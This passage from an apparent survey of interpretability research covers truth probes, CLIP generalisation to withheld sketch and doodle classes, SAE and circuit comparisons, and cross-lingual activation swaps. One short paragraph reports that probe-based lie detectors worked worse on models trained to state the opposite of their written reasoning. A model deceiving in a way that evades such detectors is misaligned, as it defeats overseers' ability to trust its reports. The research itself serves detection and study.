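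Leaving a whole domain out of training tests whether a probe has found one shared truth direction or combined several separate ones. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, did this with seven sets of questions, using probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Probes trained on six sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted combination of the six separate probes also did worse, even though its weights were chosen using labels from the seventh set. This is the strongest support for the view that probes trained on several domains together merely combine separate signals.

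Two of their other arguments are weaker. A probe trained on all seven sets performed about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, which they take as evidence that the directions barely overlap. But if the probes had a common part, adding them would reinforce it, so the result is also consistent with a shared direction. They also note that a t-SNE map groups the answers by task first and by correctness second, but separate clusters for each task do not rule out a shared direction.

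For simple statements, however, the evidence favors a shared signal. A probe trained on number comparisons worked on Spanish vocabulary, and one trained on definitions worked on facts about the world, though neither was trained on examples from the second domain. A sum of signals specific to each domain could not explain this. The two bodies of work also differ in whether they measure the truth of a short statement or the correctness of the model's own answer to a hard question. These may depend on different information inside the model. Sharing is well supported among the five types of truth, but for sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying the joint probe may well be a sum of separate signals.

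Steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal state as it runs, gives mixed evidence. Marks and Tegmark took a direction from statements about cities and their negations and added it while the 13-billion-parameter model judged Spanish translations. This moved the model's verdict on false statements 85 per cent of the way to its usual verdict on true ones. Subtracting the direction moved the verdict on true statements 97 per cent of the way to the usual verdict on false ones. A truth direction from one subject therefore affected answers about another. However, a direction that separates likely from unlikely text, regardless of truth, also moved the verdicts 70 and 54 per cent of the way.

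Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability it gave the right answer to the probability it gave a wrong answer of the same kind. Directions specific to one domain raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average (about 5 per cent in the ratio), while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about 7 per cent). Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The choice of test would also explain the result, because the general direction also covers sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more on these factual questions.

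### How later training changes the geometry

Training can change how much two domains share. A chat model is a base model, which only predicts text, that has been trained further to act as an assistant. Ying and colleagues found that probes for other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar decline, though only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. The change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison does not show which caused the other.

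Training a model to lie also seems to make its lies harder for probes to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models that were instructed or otherwise prompted to lie, and the detectors generally worked better on more capable models. But both of the probes that read internal states did much worse on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed.

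## Experiments that withhold some classes from one domain

When researchers train a truth probe on some domains and test it on others, they withhold labels only from the probe. The language model has usually trained on text of every kind, so it may have learned each class-domain pair separately. In a stricter experiment, researchers train the network itself on every class in some domains but only some classes in another, then test it on the missing pairs. In the running example, the missing pair could be sketched butterflies.

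Recognising sketched butterflies without having trained on any is stronger evidence of a shared concept than clustering class-domain pairs seen in training. The network can't have learned sketched butterflies separately or linked them to other butterflies through a shared training label, so it has to rely on what it learned from butterflies in other domains. The result should still be compared with that of a network that has never trained on sketches, because some sketched butterflies look enough like photographs for such a network to recognise them.

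Madan (2020) used this design in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, withholding some combinations of object category and viewing angle from training. With the number of training images held constant, networks that trained on more combinations did better on the withheld ones and worse on the ones they had trained on.

### The CLIP experiment

The most detailed test with visual domains uses CLIP, a type of network that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It learns from captioned images, with one part embedding images and another embedding text in the same space. Training moves each image towards its own caption and away from others. To classify an image, CLIP embeds a caption for each class, such as "a sketch of a penguin", and chooses the class whose caption is closest to the image.

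CLIP models trained on huge web collections recognise sketches and paintings well, but those collections contain many of both. *In search of forgotten domain generalization* tests CLIP models trained on web images filtered by style, and reports that training examples from the test domain explain a significant portion of the usual performance. Success on sketches is therefore weak evidence of shared concepts unless researchers control which sketches are in the training data.

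Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled this by training their own CLIP models. They started with ImageNet-Captions, a set of mostly natural images with captions, and added pictures from DomainNet. DomainNet has 345 classes, each in natural images and in five other domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraws", which are doodles. They picked 15 varied classes to withhold, including penguins, pizzas, saxophones and traffic lights. For each test domain they compared four training mixtures:

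- **Natural-only:** natural images of all the classes.
- **Leave-out-domain:** every domain except the test domain.
- **Low-diversity:** natural images, plus the other 330 classes in the test domain.
- **High-diversity:** every domain, with only the 15 classes missing from the test domain.

The team then ran the same test on every model, using pictures of the 15 withheld classes in the test domain. Any of the 345 classes was a possible answer, so random guessing would be right 0.3 per cent of the time. The team used the same network design and training procedure throughout and trained on each mixture three times. They also removed images when they added domains, which kept the mixtures for a given test domain similar in size. Extra data alone therefore would not explain a gain from extra domains.

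The table gives the accuracy on the withheld classes for sketches and doodles, along with two further conditions.

| Training images | Withheld sketches | Withheld doodles |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-only | 19.5% | 0.8% |
| Leave-out-domain | 30.1% | 4.8% |
| Low-diversity | 19.2% | 2.0% |
| High-diversity | 28.1% | 1.7% |
| High-diversity, but with sketches only of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% | Not tested |
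| High-diversity, with the 15 classes included in the test domain | 44.3% | 51.5% |

### Partial transfer to sketches

The natural-only model already recognised 19.5 per cent of the sketches, which makes it a better baseline than chance. Adding clipart, infographics, paintings and doodles raised accuracy to 30.1 per cent without any DomainNet sketches. Added one at a time, clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles helped little or did slight harm. Both the variety of domains and their resemblance to the test domain matter.

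Adding sketches of the other 330 classes did not improve accuracy, which was 28.1 per cent with them and 30.1 per cent without. The 2-point drop is slightly larger than the spread between training runs (1.4 points without the sketches and 0.8 with them), but with only three runs of each, it could still be chance. Even so, the lack of a gain is surprising, because the high-diversity models had trained on sketches of other classes.

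Kempf and colleagues suspected that when every training sketch belongs to one of 330 classes, a network learns that sketches always belong to those classes, and so mislabels sketches of anything else, such as a penguin. To test this, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the 345 possible answers. A bias towards those classes could not cause errors in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9 per cent. Ordinary image classifiers, which train on class labels instead of captions, improved from 22.2 to 30.1 per cent after the same change.

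A further experiment mixed the two kinds of sketch and gradually removed classes from the set of possible answers. Accuracy rose at nearly every step, which makes the shortcut a convincing explanation. A low score on withheld pairs can therefore come from a bias in the network's answers, even when its representation of the class carries over to the new domain.

The 36.9 per cent condition closes about 70 per cent of the gap between the natural-only model and the model that had trained on sketches of the withheld classes. Measured from the leave-out-domain model, it closes about half. What the network learns about penguins in other domains clearly carries over to sketches, but it still gains a lot from seeing sketched penguins. The team also added the missing pictures to the training data in stages, from 5 to 80 per cent. Accuracy on sketches rose roughly in proportion and reached its maximum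 only when all the pictures were included. If the network had needed only a small correction for the sketch domain, the first few pictures should have produced most of the improvement.

### Aligned doodles, failed recognition

Doodles gave a very different result. A high-diversity model trained on doodles of 330 classes recognised 50.7 per cent of doodles from those classes, but only 1.7 per cent from the 15 withheld classes. A model that had trained on doodles of the withheld classes recognised 51.5 per cent of them, so the doodles were not too crude to classify.

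The captions are one possible explanation. DomainNet has no captions, so Kempf and colleagues wrote them from templates. Half named the domain, as in "a doodle of a lion", and half used a neutral word, as in "an image of a lion". To match a doodle with a caption that mentions doodles, CLIP has to record the domain in the embedding. A plot of the image embeddings did show the doodles in a separate region. The plot is a UMAP projection, according to Ecosyste.ms' *understanding-clip-ood*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the instructions for the study's code.

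The team then trained a new model with only neutral captions. On its UMAP plot, the doodles were much better aligned with the other domains, but recognition did not improve.

| Captions | Doodles of the 330 seen classes | Doodles of the 15 withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| Half name the domain | 50.7% | 1.7% |
| All neutral | 46.2% | 0.7% |

This is the clearest case in which a network's plot suggests shared representations but the network fails the corresponding test. A reader who saw only the second plot would probably have concluded that the model treats doodles like other pictures. An accuracy of 46.2 per cent on 330 classes would have seemed to confirm it.

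Kempf and colleagues conclude that the final embeddings can be aligned even though the computations leading to them are not, but the plot shows only that doodles as a group occupy the same regions as other images. It doesn't show that penguin doodles lie near penguin photographs. CLIP classifies an image using only its final embedding, so a penguin doodle with the same embedding as a correctly classified penguin photograph would also be classified correctly. Since accuracy on the withheld doodles was 0.7 per cent, nearly all of them must lie somewhere else. Plotting only the 15 withheld classes, coloured by class, would have tested class alignment more directly. Measuring cross-domain class agreement in the full embedding would have been better still, because UMAP doesn't reliably preserve the positions of clusters.

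### Features shared in the final embedding

Kempf and colleagues compared the domains inside their models in four ways. The first uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each embedding as a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers also apply SAEs to language models, for instance to compare languages. For an embedding a, the SAE computes:

features f = ReLU(W₁ a)

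reconstruction â = W₂ f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that training adjusts to reduce:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the error in reconstructing the embedding. The second penalises active features, so most features are zero for any given image. Ideally, each active feature stands for something recognisable, such as stripes or wheels, which the individual numbers in an embedding seldom do. Here the SAE had 4,096 features for an embedding of 1,024 numbers.

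For each withheld class, the team listed the most important features in two domains and measured how much the lists overlapped. If photographed and sketched lions shared 6 of their top 10 features, the overlap would be 60 per cent. The team did this for the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 features and averaged the results.

| Change from the natural-only model | Clipart | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap, leave-out-domain | +7.1 points | +4.1 points |
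| Feature overlap, high-diversity | +6.9 points | +3.4 points |
| Accuracy, leave-out-domain | +6.5 points | +2.9 points |
| Accuracy, high-diversity | +9.1 points | +3.4 points |

Models that generalised better shared more features, and both increases were larger for clipart than for sketches. But in both domains the high-diversity model was slightly more accurate than the leave-out-domain model and had slightly less overlap. The increases are modest, and each model had its own SAE, so some of the difference may reflect how well each SAE worked. SAEs trained on the main models gave poor features, so the team instead used models trained on a base of CC12M, a larger set of captioned images. CC12M contains many sketches and clipart images, which weakens the claim that these pairs were new. The published comparison leaves out doodles, so the evidence about them comes from the other three methods.

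### Similarity between classes, layer by layer

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can compare two domains at any layer. It asks whether the classes that resemble each other in one domain also resemble each other in the other. For each domain, the analyst averages the embeddings of each class and subtracts the overall average. The dot products between every pair of class averages then form a table, K for one domain and L for the other. Apart from a correction for small samples that Kempf and colleagues apply, the score is:

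CKA = Σ K(i,j) L(i,j) / √( Σ K(i,j)² · Σ L(i,j)² )

Suppose a network embeds photographs of clocks and watches at 1 on an axis, and photographs of butterflies and moths at −1. Every entry in the photograph table is then 1 or −1. If the sketches follow the same grouping, the two tables are identical and CKA is 1. If sketched clocks group with butterflies and sketched watches with moths, the products of corresponding entries sum to zero and CKA is 0.

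CKA ignores the direction of the axes. If the photographs and sketches had the same pattern of resemblances but varied along perpendicular axes, the score would still be 1, but a probe trained on the photographs would be at chance on the sketches. A high CKA therefore can't distinguish aligned clusters from some unaligned ones. A low CKA is more informative, because it shows that even the pattern of resemblances differs between domains.

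In the model with neutral captions, doodles had the lowest CKA with the other domains, and the gap was wider for the withheld classes. This suggests that the network processes doodles differently before the final embedding, which could explain why it fails to recognise doodles of the withheld classes. But the wider gap may be partly a result of that failure. *Dogs aren’t Cars* argues that when inputs span many categories, CKA measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. A network that confuses penguin doodles with other things will represent them as similar to the wrong classes. The gap for the 330 seen classes is better evidence, since the network recognised nearly half of those doodles.

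### Shared neurons and circuits

CKA compares activity, some of which may have no effect on the answer, so the third comparison considers only the neurons that matter to the answer. A neuron's indirect effect on a class is the change in that class's score when the neuron's activity is set to zero. Measuring this for every neuron would take too long, so Kempf and colleagues estimated it from how sensitive the score was to the neuron's activity at ten steps between zero and its normal level. For each class in each domain, they kept the most important 10 per cent of neurons in every layer.

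They compared two sets of important neurons with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. If each set has 100 neurons and 40 are in both, the index is 40/160, or 0.25. Two random sets of 100 from a layer of 1,000 would typically share about 10, for an index of about 0.05. Doodles shared the fewest important neurons with other domains, especially for the withheld classes.

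The same neurons could still be connected in different ways, so the last comparison includes the connections. For each important neuron, the team found the three neurons in earlier layers that influenced it most. The neurons and these links form a graph, which they call the circuit for that class and domain. They compared circuits with a Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which gives every neuron a label, then replaces it with a new label that represents the neuron and its neighbours. After three rounds, each label describes the part of the graph around its neuron. Circuits that share many labels score close to 1, and circuits that share none score 0.

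| Domain | Circuit similarity to other domains, all classes | Withheld classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 0.281 | 0.278 |
| Natural images | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| Sketches | 0.273 | 0.275 |
| Paintings | 0.266 | 0.274 |
| Infographics | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Doodles | 0.218 | 0.211 |

The other five domains average 0.268, so doodles score about 19 per cent lower, a modest difference compared with the collapse in accuracy. The score for infographics is almost halfway between those for doodles and clipart. The comparison would be easier to interpret with a baseline, such as the similarity between circuits for two different classes in the same domain. If lions and tractors scored 0.2, then 0.218 would mean that doodles share almost nothing specific to the class, but if they scored 0.05, it would mean that doodles share a good deal.

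Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires enough shared features and circuitry. Doodles are the outlier on three measures, but these are not independent because they come from the same model. The link between sharing and generalisation also depends heavily on doodles. Among the other domains, paintings had slightly lower circuit similarity than sketches, yet accuracy on withheld paintings was much closer to that of a model trained on them. The accuracies were 34.6 and 41.8 per cent for paintings, and 28.1 and 44.3 per cent for sketches. This comparison is rough because the similarities and accuracies come from different models, but it does not suggest that sharing and generalisation are closely related.

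Although the estimates of each neuron's effect are causal, the conclusion about sharing is correlational. An experiment would give stronger evidence if it changed how much two domains share, kept the images the same, and measured accuracy on the withheld class-domain pairs.

Madan shows that sharing does not always help. Separate networks for category and viewpoint did much better on withheld combinations than a network that learned both, although the shared network did better on familiar ones. This is compatible with the CLIP result, because Madan tested sharing between two tasks, while the circuits in CLIP concern one task in several domains. Still, "more sharing" is too vague as advice for improving generalisation.

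### Why the doodles fail

Doodles may have too few visual cues in common with the other domains for the network to process them with shared circuits. A photograph, a painting and a detailed sketch of a lion can all show a mane and a muzzle, while a doodle may have only a circle with lines around it. Low circuit similarity would then result from the images. Kempf and colleagues include this explanation in their account.

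The shortcut that affected sketches probably affects doodles too. Accuracy on the withheld doodles was 4.8 per cent when the model was trained on no doodles and 1.7 per cent when it was trained on doodles of the other 330 classes. For ordinary classifiers, it fell from 10.1 to 0.7 per cent. Training on some doodles made recognition of the withheld ones worse, as would happen if the network learned that doodles always belong to those 330 classes.

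The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that had never seen a doodle could not have learned which classes doodles belong to, yet it still got fewer than 5 per cent right. The main cause is therefore more likely a lack of shared cues, with the shortcut removing most of the little transfer there was.

Allowing only the 15 withheld classes as answers could further separate the two explanations, because a bias towards the other 330 would no longer matter. Random guessing would then be right 6.7 per cent of the time. A score of 40 per cent would mean that the embeddings of withheld doodles encode the class in a form shared with other domains, and that the bias had hidden this. A score near 7 per cent would suggest that the cues are missing.

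### Why more domains help

Experiments with simpler images help explain why variety in training matters. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) arranged two properties, such as colour and shape, in a grid with n values each, and trained a network on only k combinations for each value. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, they trained it on 8 of the 16 combinations and tested it on the other 8.

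Adding more property values and more combinations improved accuracy on the withheld combinations, but adding more images of the same combinations did not. With little variety, the networks relied on misleading cues. With moderate variety, the properties were distinguishable in the embeddings but did not combine in a simple way. With high variety, an embedding became approximately the sum of one part for each property, as in the aligned arrangement.

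Uselis and colleagues prove that with such sums, two combinations per value are enough to get all the others right. Suppose the network has seen red circles, blue circles and blue triangles. The embedding of a red triangle follows by arithmetic:

red triangle = red circle − blue circle + blue triangle

The circle and blue parts cancel. In the same way, a sketched butterfly would be a photographed butterfly plus a sketched clock minus a photographed clock. A network without this structure cannot derive the missing pair this way. Kempf and colleagues used only six domains, which may be too few to force a network to separate class from domain.

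The researchers chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the withheld combinations, which favoured the networks, but the networks still struggled when variety was low. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than chance but far from perfectly. The combinations were withheld only from the data used to train the classifier added on top of these models, and may well have appeared in the models' original training data.

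The same uncertainty affects other tests of pretrained models. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), a CLIP model trained further on images of single coloured shapes recognised 95.6 per cent of familiar colour-shape combinations and 91.2 per cent of withheld ones. For another model, ViLT, the figures were 94.7 and 63.5 per cent. But CLIP scored 87.4 per cent on the withheld combinations before the extra training, so recombining what it learned from the familiar ones can't explain most of its success.

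Withholding can also be used to test networks that generate images. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) asked three models for pictures with a withheld combination of three attributes, then found the real image most similar to each picture. That image had the requested combination for 21 to 31 per cent of the pictures, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected by chance from eight possible combinations. There is still no standard way to run such tests, according to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which proposes one and applies it to more than 5,000 vision models.

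### Withholding pairs from very large models

Kempf and colleagues repeated their experiment with other image encoders, another training loss and larger base datasets. Variety usually helped, but the gains were smaller with the larger bases, and the largest had only about 10 million images. With CC12M, even the natural-only model recognised 48.3 per cent of the withheld sketches, probably because some of its supposedly natural images were sketches. It is harder to be sure that a class-domain pair is missing from a larger dataset.

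Retraining a web-scale model for every set of withheld pairs would take a great deal of compute. One alternative is to search the existing training data for combinations that never occur. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* did this for combinations of objects and found that statistics of the training data accurately predict how well CLIP handles them. Another alternative is to make a trained model forget a domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* did this with CLIP, and existing methods for making the model more robust then performed significantly worse. But forgetting is a weaker control than withholding, because a model that no longer recognises sketches may still keep features it first learned from them.

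## Comparing and swapping representations across languages

Researchers can't easily withhold a class-domain pair from the training text of a large language model, but languages have an advantage over pictures as domains. A sentence and its translation differ in little besides language, while a photograph and a sketch of a clock usually differ in shape, angle and background as well as style. Researchers can therefore hold the meaning fixed, change only the language, and compare the two embeddings. They can also insert the embedding from one language into the model's run on text in another, to test whether the model uses what the two embeddings have in common.

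### One sentence in two scripts

Even a good translation changes word order, grammar and some shades of meaning. Serbian text can be rewritten without these changes, because Serbian speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and the letters convert almost perfectly between them. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used this to test five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A language model processes text in short chunks called tokens, and the two scripts have no tokens in common, so the model cannot match the two versions by their surface form.

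The test used 30 triplets, each with a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne took the embedding of each sentence's last token at three or four layers per model, and used an SAE to list which of 65,536 features were active. To compare two sentences with active features A and B, Karne used the Jaccard index, as Kempf and colleagues did for neurons:

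J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The last column of the table converts the average overlaps into a more familiar form, supposing that every sentence activates 100 features.

| Pair of sentences | Average overlap | Features in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.58 | 73 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 | 70 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 | 64 |
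| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.28 | 44 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 | 32 |

Two unrelated sentences already have 44 features in common, so the 0.58 is hard to interpret without the 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Both figures are averages, and the gap between them varies widely across models. In the smallest model, the overlap was 0.50 for the same sentence and about 0.42 for unrelated ones, a gap of 0.08. In the largest, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21, a gap of 0.44. Most of the evidence for features that don't depend on the script therefore comes from the larger models.

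Changing the script preserves the words as well as the meaning, so a model that recognised the same word in both alphabets would also score well. The 0.47 for paraphrases in different scripts is better evidence about meaning, though a paraphrase can keep some of the original words. The study is also small and covers one family of models and one SAE setting. Its main limitation, which Karne acknowledges, is that a feature can be active in both scripts without affecting what the model writes in either, so overlap does not show that the model uses the feature.

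### Features that belong to one language

Models also have features that respond to only one language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for them in Llama 3.2 1B using text in 15 languages. A feature counted as specific to French, for example, if it was active on more than 10 per cent of French tokens and in at least 98 per cent of French examples, and if its rate in every other language was less than half its rate in French. Of about two million features, 540 met these criteria for one of the languages.

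Most of the 540 features were in the middle and late layers, while features common to nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Suppressing the features of one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others. Activating them could shift the model's output towards that language. These features therefore affect the model's behaviour, which the Serbian study did not show for the overlapping features.

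Languages also differ along consistent directions. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the differences between words and their translations to estimate a direction for each of 28 pairs of European languages in three models. After adjusting for how each model's word vectors vary, they found that directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular. The exceptions tended to involve related languages. Adding a direction to a model's state shifted the odds of the next word but gave only limited control over the text the model generated.

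None of this rules out shared concepts. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, describe how the two could coexist:

embedding = concept part + language part

If the two parts lie in perpendicular subspaces, this is the aligned arrangement, with languages as the domains. "Cat" and "chat" would have the same concept part and different language parts.

The division may be imperfect. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with matched models trained on English and a second language. The second language changed how English concepts related to one another, and the difference remained after the researchers explicitly aligned the embeddings. In 32 comparisons, it was larger than the difference between English-only training runs. A concept part shaped by several languages can therefore differ from one shaped by English alone.

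### Moving a concept from one run to another

If a model represents concept and language separately, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dumas and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, with prompts that gave five example translations and then a word to translate.

They ran the model on two prompts. The source prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Using a method called activation patching, they saved the model's internal state at one layer of the source run, overwrote the state at the same layer of the target run with it, and let the target run continue. In the first version, they replaced the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

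| Layer of the swap | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Swaps in the early layers had no effect. Swaps in the middle layers carried over the output language but not the word, and swaps in later layers carried over both. The model therefore seems to compute the output language before the word.

None of these swaps gave "book" in Chinese, the result that would show a concept moving while the language stays. To get it, Dumas and colleagues moved the swap to the last token of the word being translated. In the target run, they replaced the state for the French "lemon" with the state for the German "book" at a chosen layer and all later layers. When the replacement began between layers 0 and 15, the model gave "book" in Chinese with high probability. Starting at layer 16 or later did not work, because the information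 about the lemon had already moved to the end of the prompt.

This result still has two explanations. The model might have one concept of a book, which it can use when producing any language. Or it might have a German concept of a book and a separate procedure for translating German into Chinese, which the swap triggered.

To separate them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for the same word from five source prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages. If the concept part is the same in every language, averaging leaves it at full strength. If each language has its own version and the versions are perpendicular, averaging reduces each to a fifth of its strength, and the five could interfere with each other. The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability with the averaged state than with a state from a single language. Averaging over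 different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain came from mixing languages.

The same improvement appeared in other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B. This is good evidence for a shared concept part, but Dumas and colleagues tested only simple words with close equivalents in every language, not words like *Waldeinsamkeit*, German for the feeling of being alone in the woods. The shared part may also be biased towards English, since earlier work found that the intermediate states of Llama 2 often decode to English words first.

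### The controls a swap needs

A changed answer is only informative beside the results of other swaps. A swap within one language gives a ceiling, because even replacing one English state with another does not always change the answer. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, report their results against a ceiling of this kind. A random change of the same size gives a floor, since any large disturbance can change an answer. The two can be combined into one number:

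share of the ceiling = (cross-language rate − random rate) / (same-language rate − random rate)

Suppose a swap produces the intended word 72 per cent of the time across languages, 80 per cent within one language and 2 per cent with a random direction. After subtracting the 2 per cent baseline from both rates, the cross-language effect is 70/78, or about 90 per cent, of the within-language effect.

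A state carrying the wrong concept is the most useful control, because it differs from the right state only in content. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used this control on reading questions that Gemma 3 4B answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They inserted the last-token state from the successful run into the failing one. At layer 17, this raised accuracy to 71 per cent. A state from a successful run on a different question gave about 26 per cent, roughly chance for four options.

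The state from the matching question carried something specific to that question, but it may have been only the answer letter, since the answers were the letters A to D in every language. Translation is a better test of whether a concept moved, because the model has to express it in new words. On translations into the same target language, the matching state raised a standard quality score by 1.8 points at layer 17, and the state from another sentence lowered it by 2.4 points. Both changes are small on a scale of 0 to 100, but they go in the directions we would expect if the content had transferred.

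Researchers who swap one part of a state can also do the reverse and swap everything except that part. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) tries both swaps on the rule that determines which language a model answers in. Replacing a small learned subspace switched the rule in 66.7 per cent of cases in one direction and 65.3 per cent in the other. Replacing everything outside the subspace never switched it.

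### Distributed alignment search

Swapping a whole state transfers many variables at once. To transfer a single variable, such as whether a noun is plural, researchers have to find where the model represents it, and it seldom has a dedicated neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate such variables. The paper explains the method using a network with two inputs and two neurons that outputs "true" only when both inputs are true.

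With a false first input and a true second one, the neurons have the values (−0.34, 0.94). With two true inputs, the values are (0.60, 1.28). The network answers "true" if the two values add up to more than 1.8. To make the first input true in the first run, one could try copying in the first neuron's value from the second run. This fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. The values become (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

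DAS swaps along a direction instead. If b is the state to be changed, s is the state that supplies the new value, and a is a direction of length 1, the new state is:

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

This gives b′ the same value as s along a and leaves its values along all perpendicular directions unchanged. In the example, the right direction is (0.94, 0.34). Along it, b has the value 0 and s has the value 1, so b′ is (−0.34 + 0.94, 0.94 + 0.34), or (0.60, 1.28). Its coordinates add up to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

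In a large network, nobody knows the right direction in advance, so DAS starts with an arbitrary one and adjusts it, using the same kind of training that produces networks, until the swaps have the intended effect on the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form for several variables, in which a learned transformation divides the state into a subspace for each variable and one more for activity that does not affect the behaviour. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

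Even a perfect score can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as "mammal" follows from "dog". DAS found a variable that seemed to represent the relation between the two words, with 100 per cent accuracy. But the variable could be broken down into two parts, each representing the identity of one word, which showed that the model was storing the words rather than the relation. In a second task, about whether pairs of items were equal, the representation of the relation could not be broken down in this way.

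### Grammar across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared features for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Across 23 languages, they trained a linear probe for each concept in each language that marks it, then found the 32 SAE features with the most influence on each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. For comparison, the features of different concepts, such as masculine gender and singular number, overlapped by 13.9 per cent on average.

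They then removed features and measured the probes' accuracy again. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced accuracy on Llama 3 to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the quarter that mattered in the most languages reduced it to 64 per cent, so a small set of widely shared features accounts for most of the drop. But this shows only which features the probes use, and a probe can use features that the model does not use.

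The translation experiment is better evidence about the model. Brinkmann and colleagues set one shared feature to an artificial value while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the targeted grammar of the translation, for example from present to past tense, and rarely disturbed other grammatical concepts. For some concepts, changing a single feature was not enough to produce the intended change. The researchers had to tune the values for each concept and language, often beyond the feature's natural range, and some outputs became nonsense. Some features with a strong effect on the probes had little effect on the text.

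Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used DAS on three constructions in up to 15 languages:

- agreement between subject and verb ("The man near the cabinet is", "The men near the cabinet are")
- the gender of a pronoun ("James lied because he", "Mary lied because she")
- questions about an object ("I know what she saw", "I know that she saw the")

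They tested mGPT, Tiny Aya and two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. In each language they learned one direction that controlled the construction, then swapped representations along that direction in the other languages. They did not refit the direction to those languages, so the test resembles training a probe on photographs and testing it on sketches.

The directions worked across languages in all four models, and significantly better than in two kinds of control. The first control applied a direction to the other two constructions. The second paired the same sentences with unrelated endings, such as "dog" and "run", to check that the direction did not just change whatever came next.

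Greater grammatical distance between two languages predicted weaker transfer of a direction at all nine sentence positions examined, with coefficients from −0.32 to −1.04 on the study's measure of the effect. Language families explained less. Silhouette scores by family ranged from −0.44 to 0.54, and many were near 0, although a PCA map of the transfer patterns seemed to group the Romance, Slavic and Germanic languages. Model size had no significant effect of its own. Sharing across languages is therefore a matter of degree, as it is for truth directions, which work in some domains and not in others.

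Boguraev and colleagues consider a simpler explanation, that DAS only found a direction linking translations of particular words, such as "is" and "è". They reply that the directions also worked with different words, and that a dictionary would not transfer better between languages with similar grammar. The first reply is stronger. In their data, grammatically similar languages also tend to have overlapping tokens and related vocabulary, both of which could help a dictionary transfer. Transfer between languages with different scripts, which also exceeded the controls, is harder to explain this way.

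### Shared features that are not interchangeable

A feature can be active in two languages but affect the model's output differently in each. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left 60 for Llama and 202 for the larger Qwen model. For each pair of languages, they found the SAE features active in both runs, replaced their values in one run with those from the other, and checked whether the model's next token changed. The ranges in the table cover the layers they tested.

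| Model | Active features common to two languages | Swaps that changed the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |
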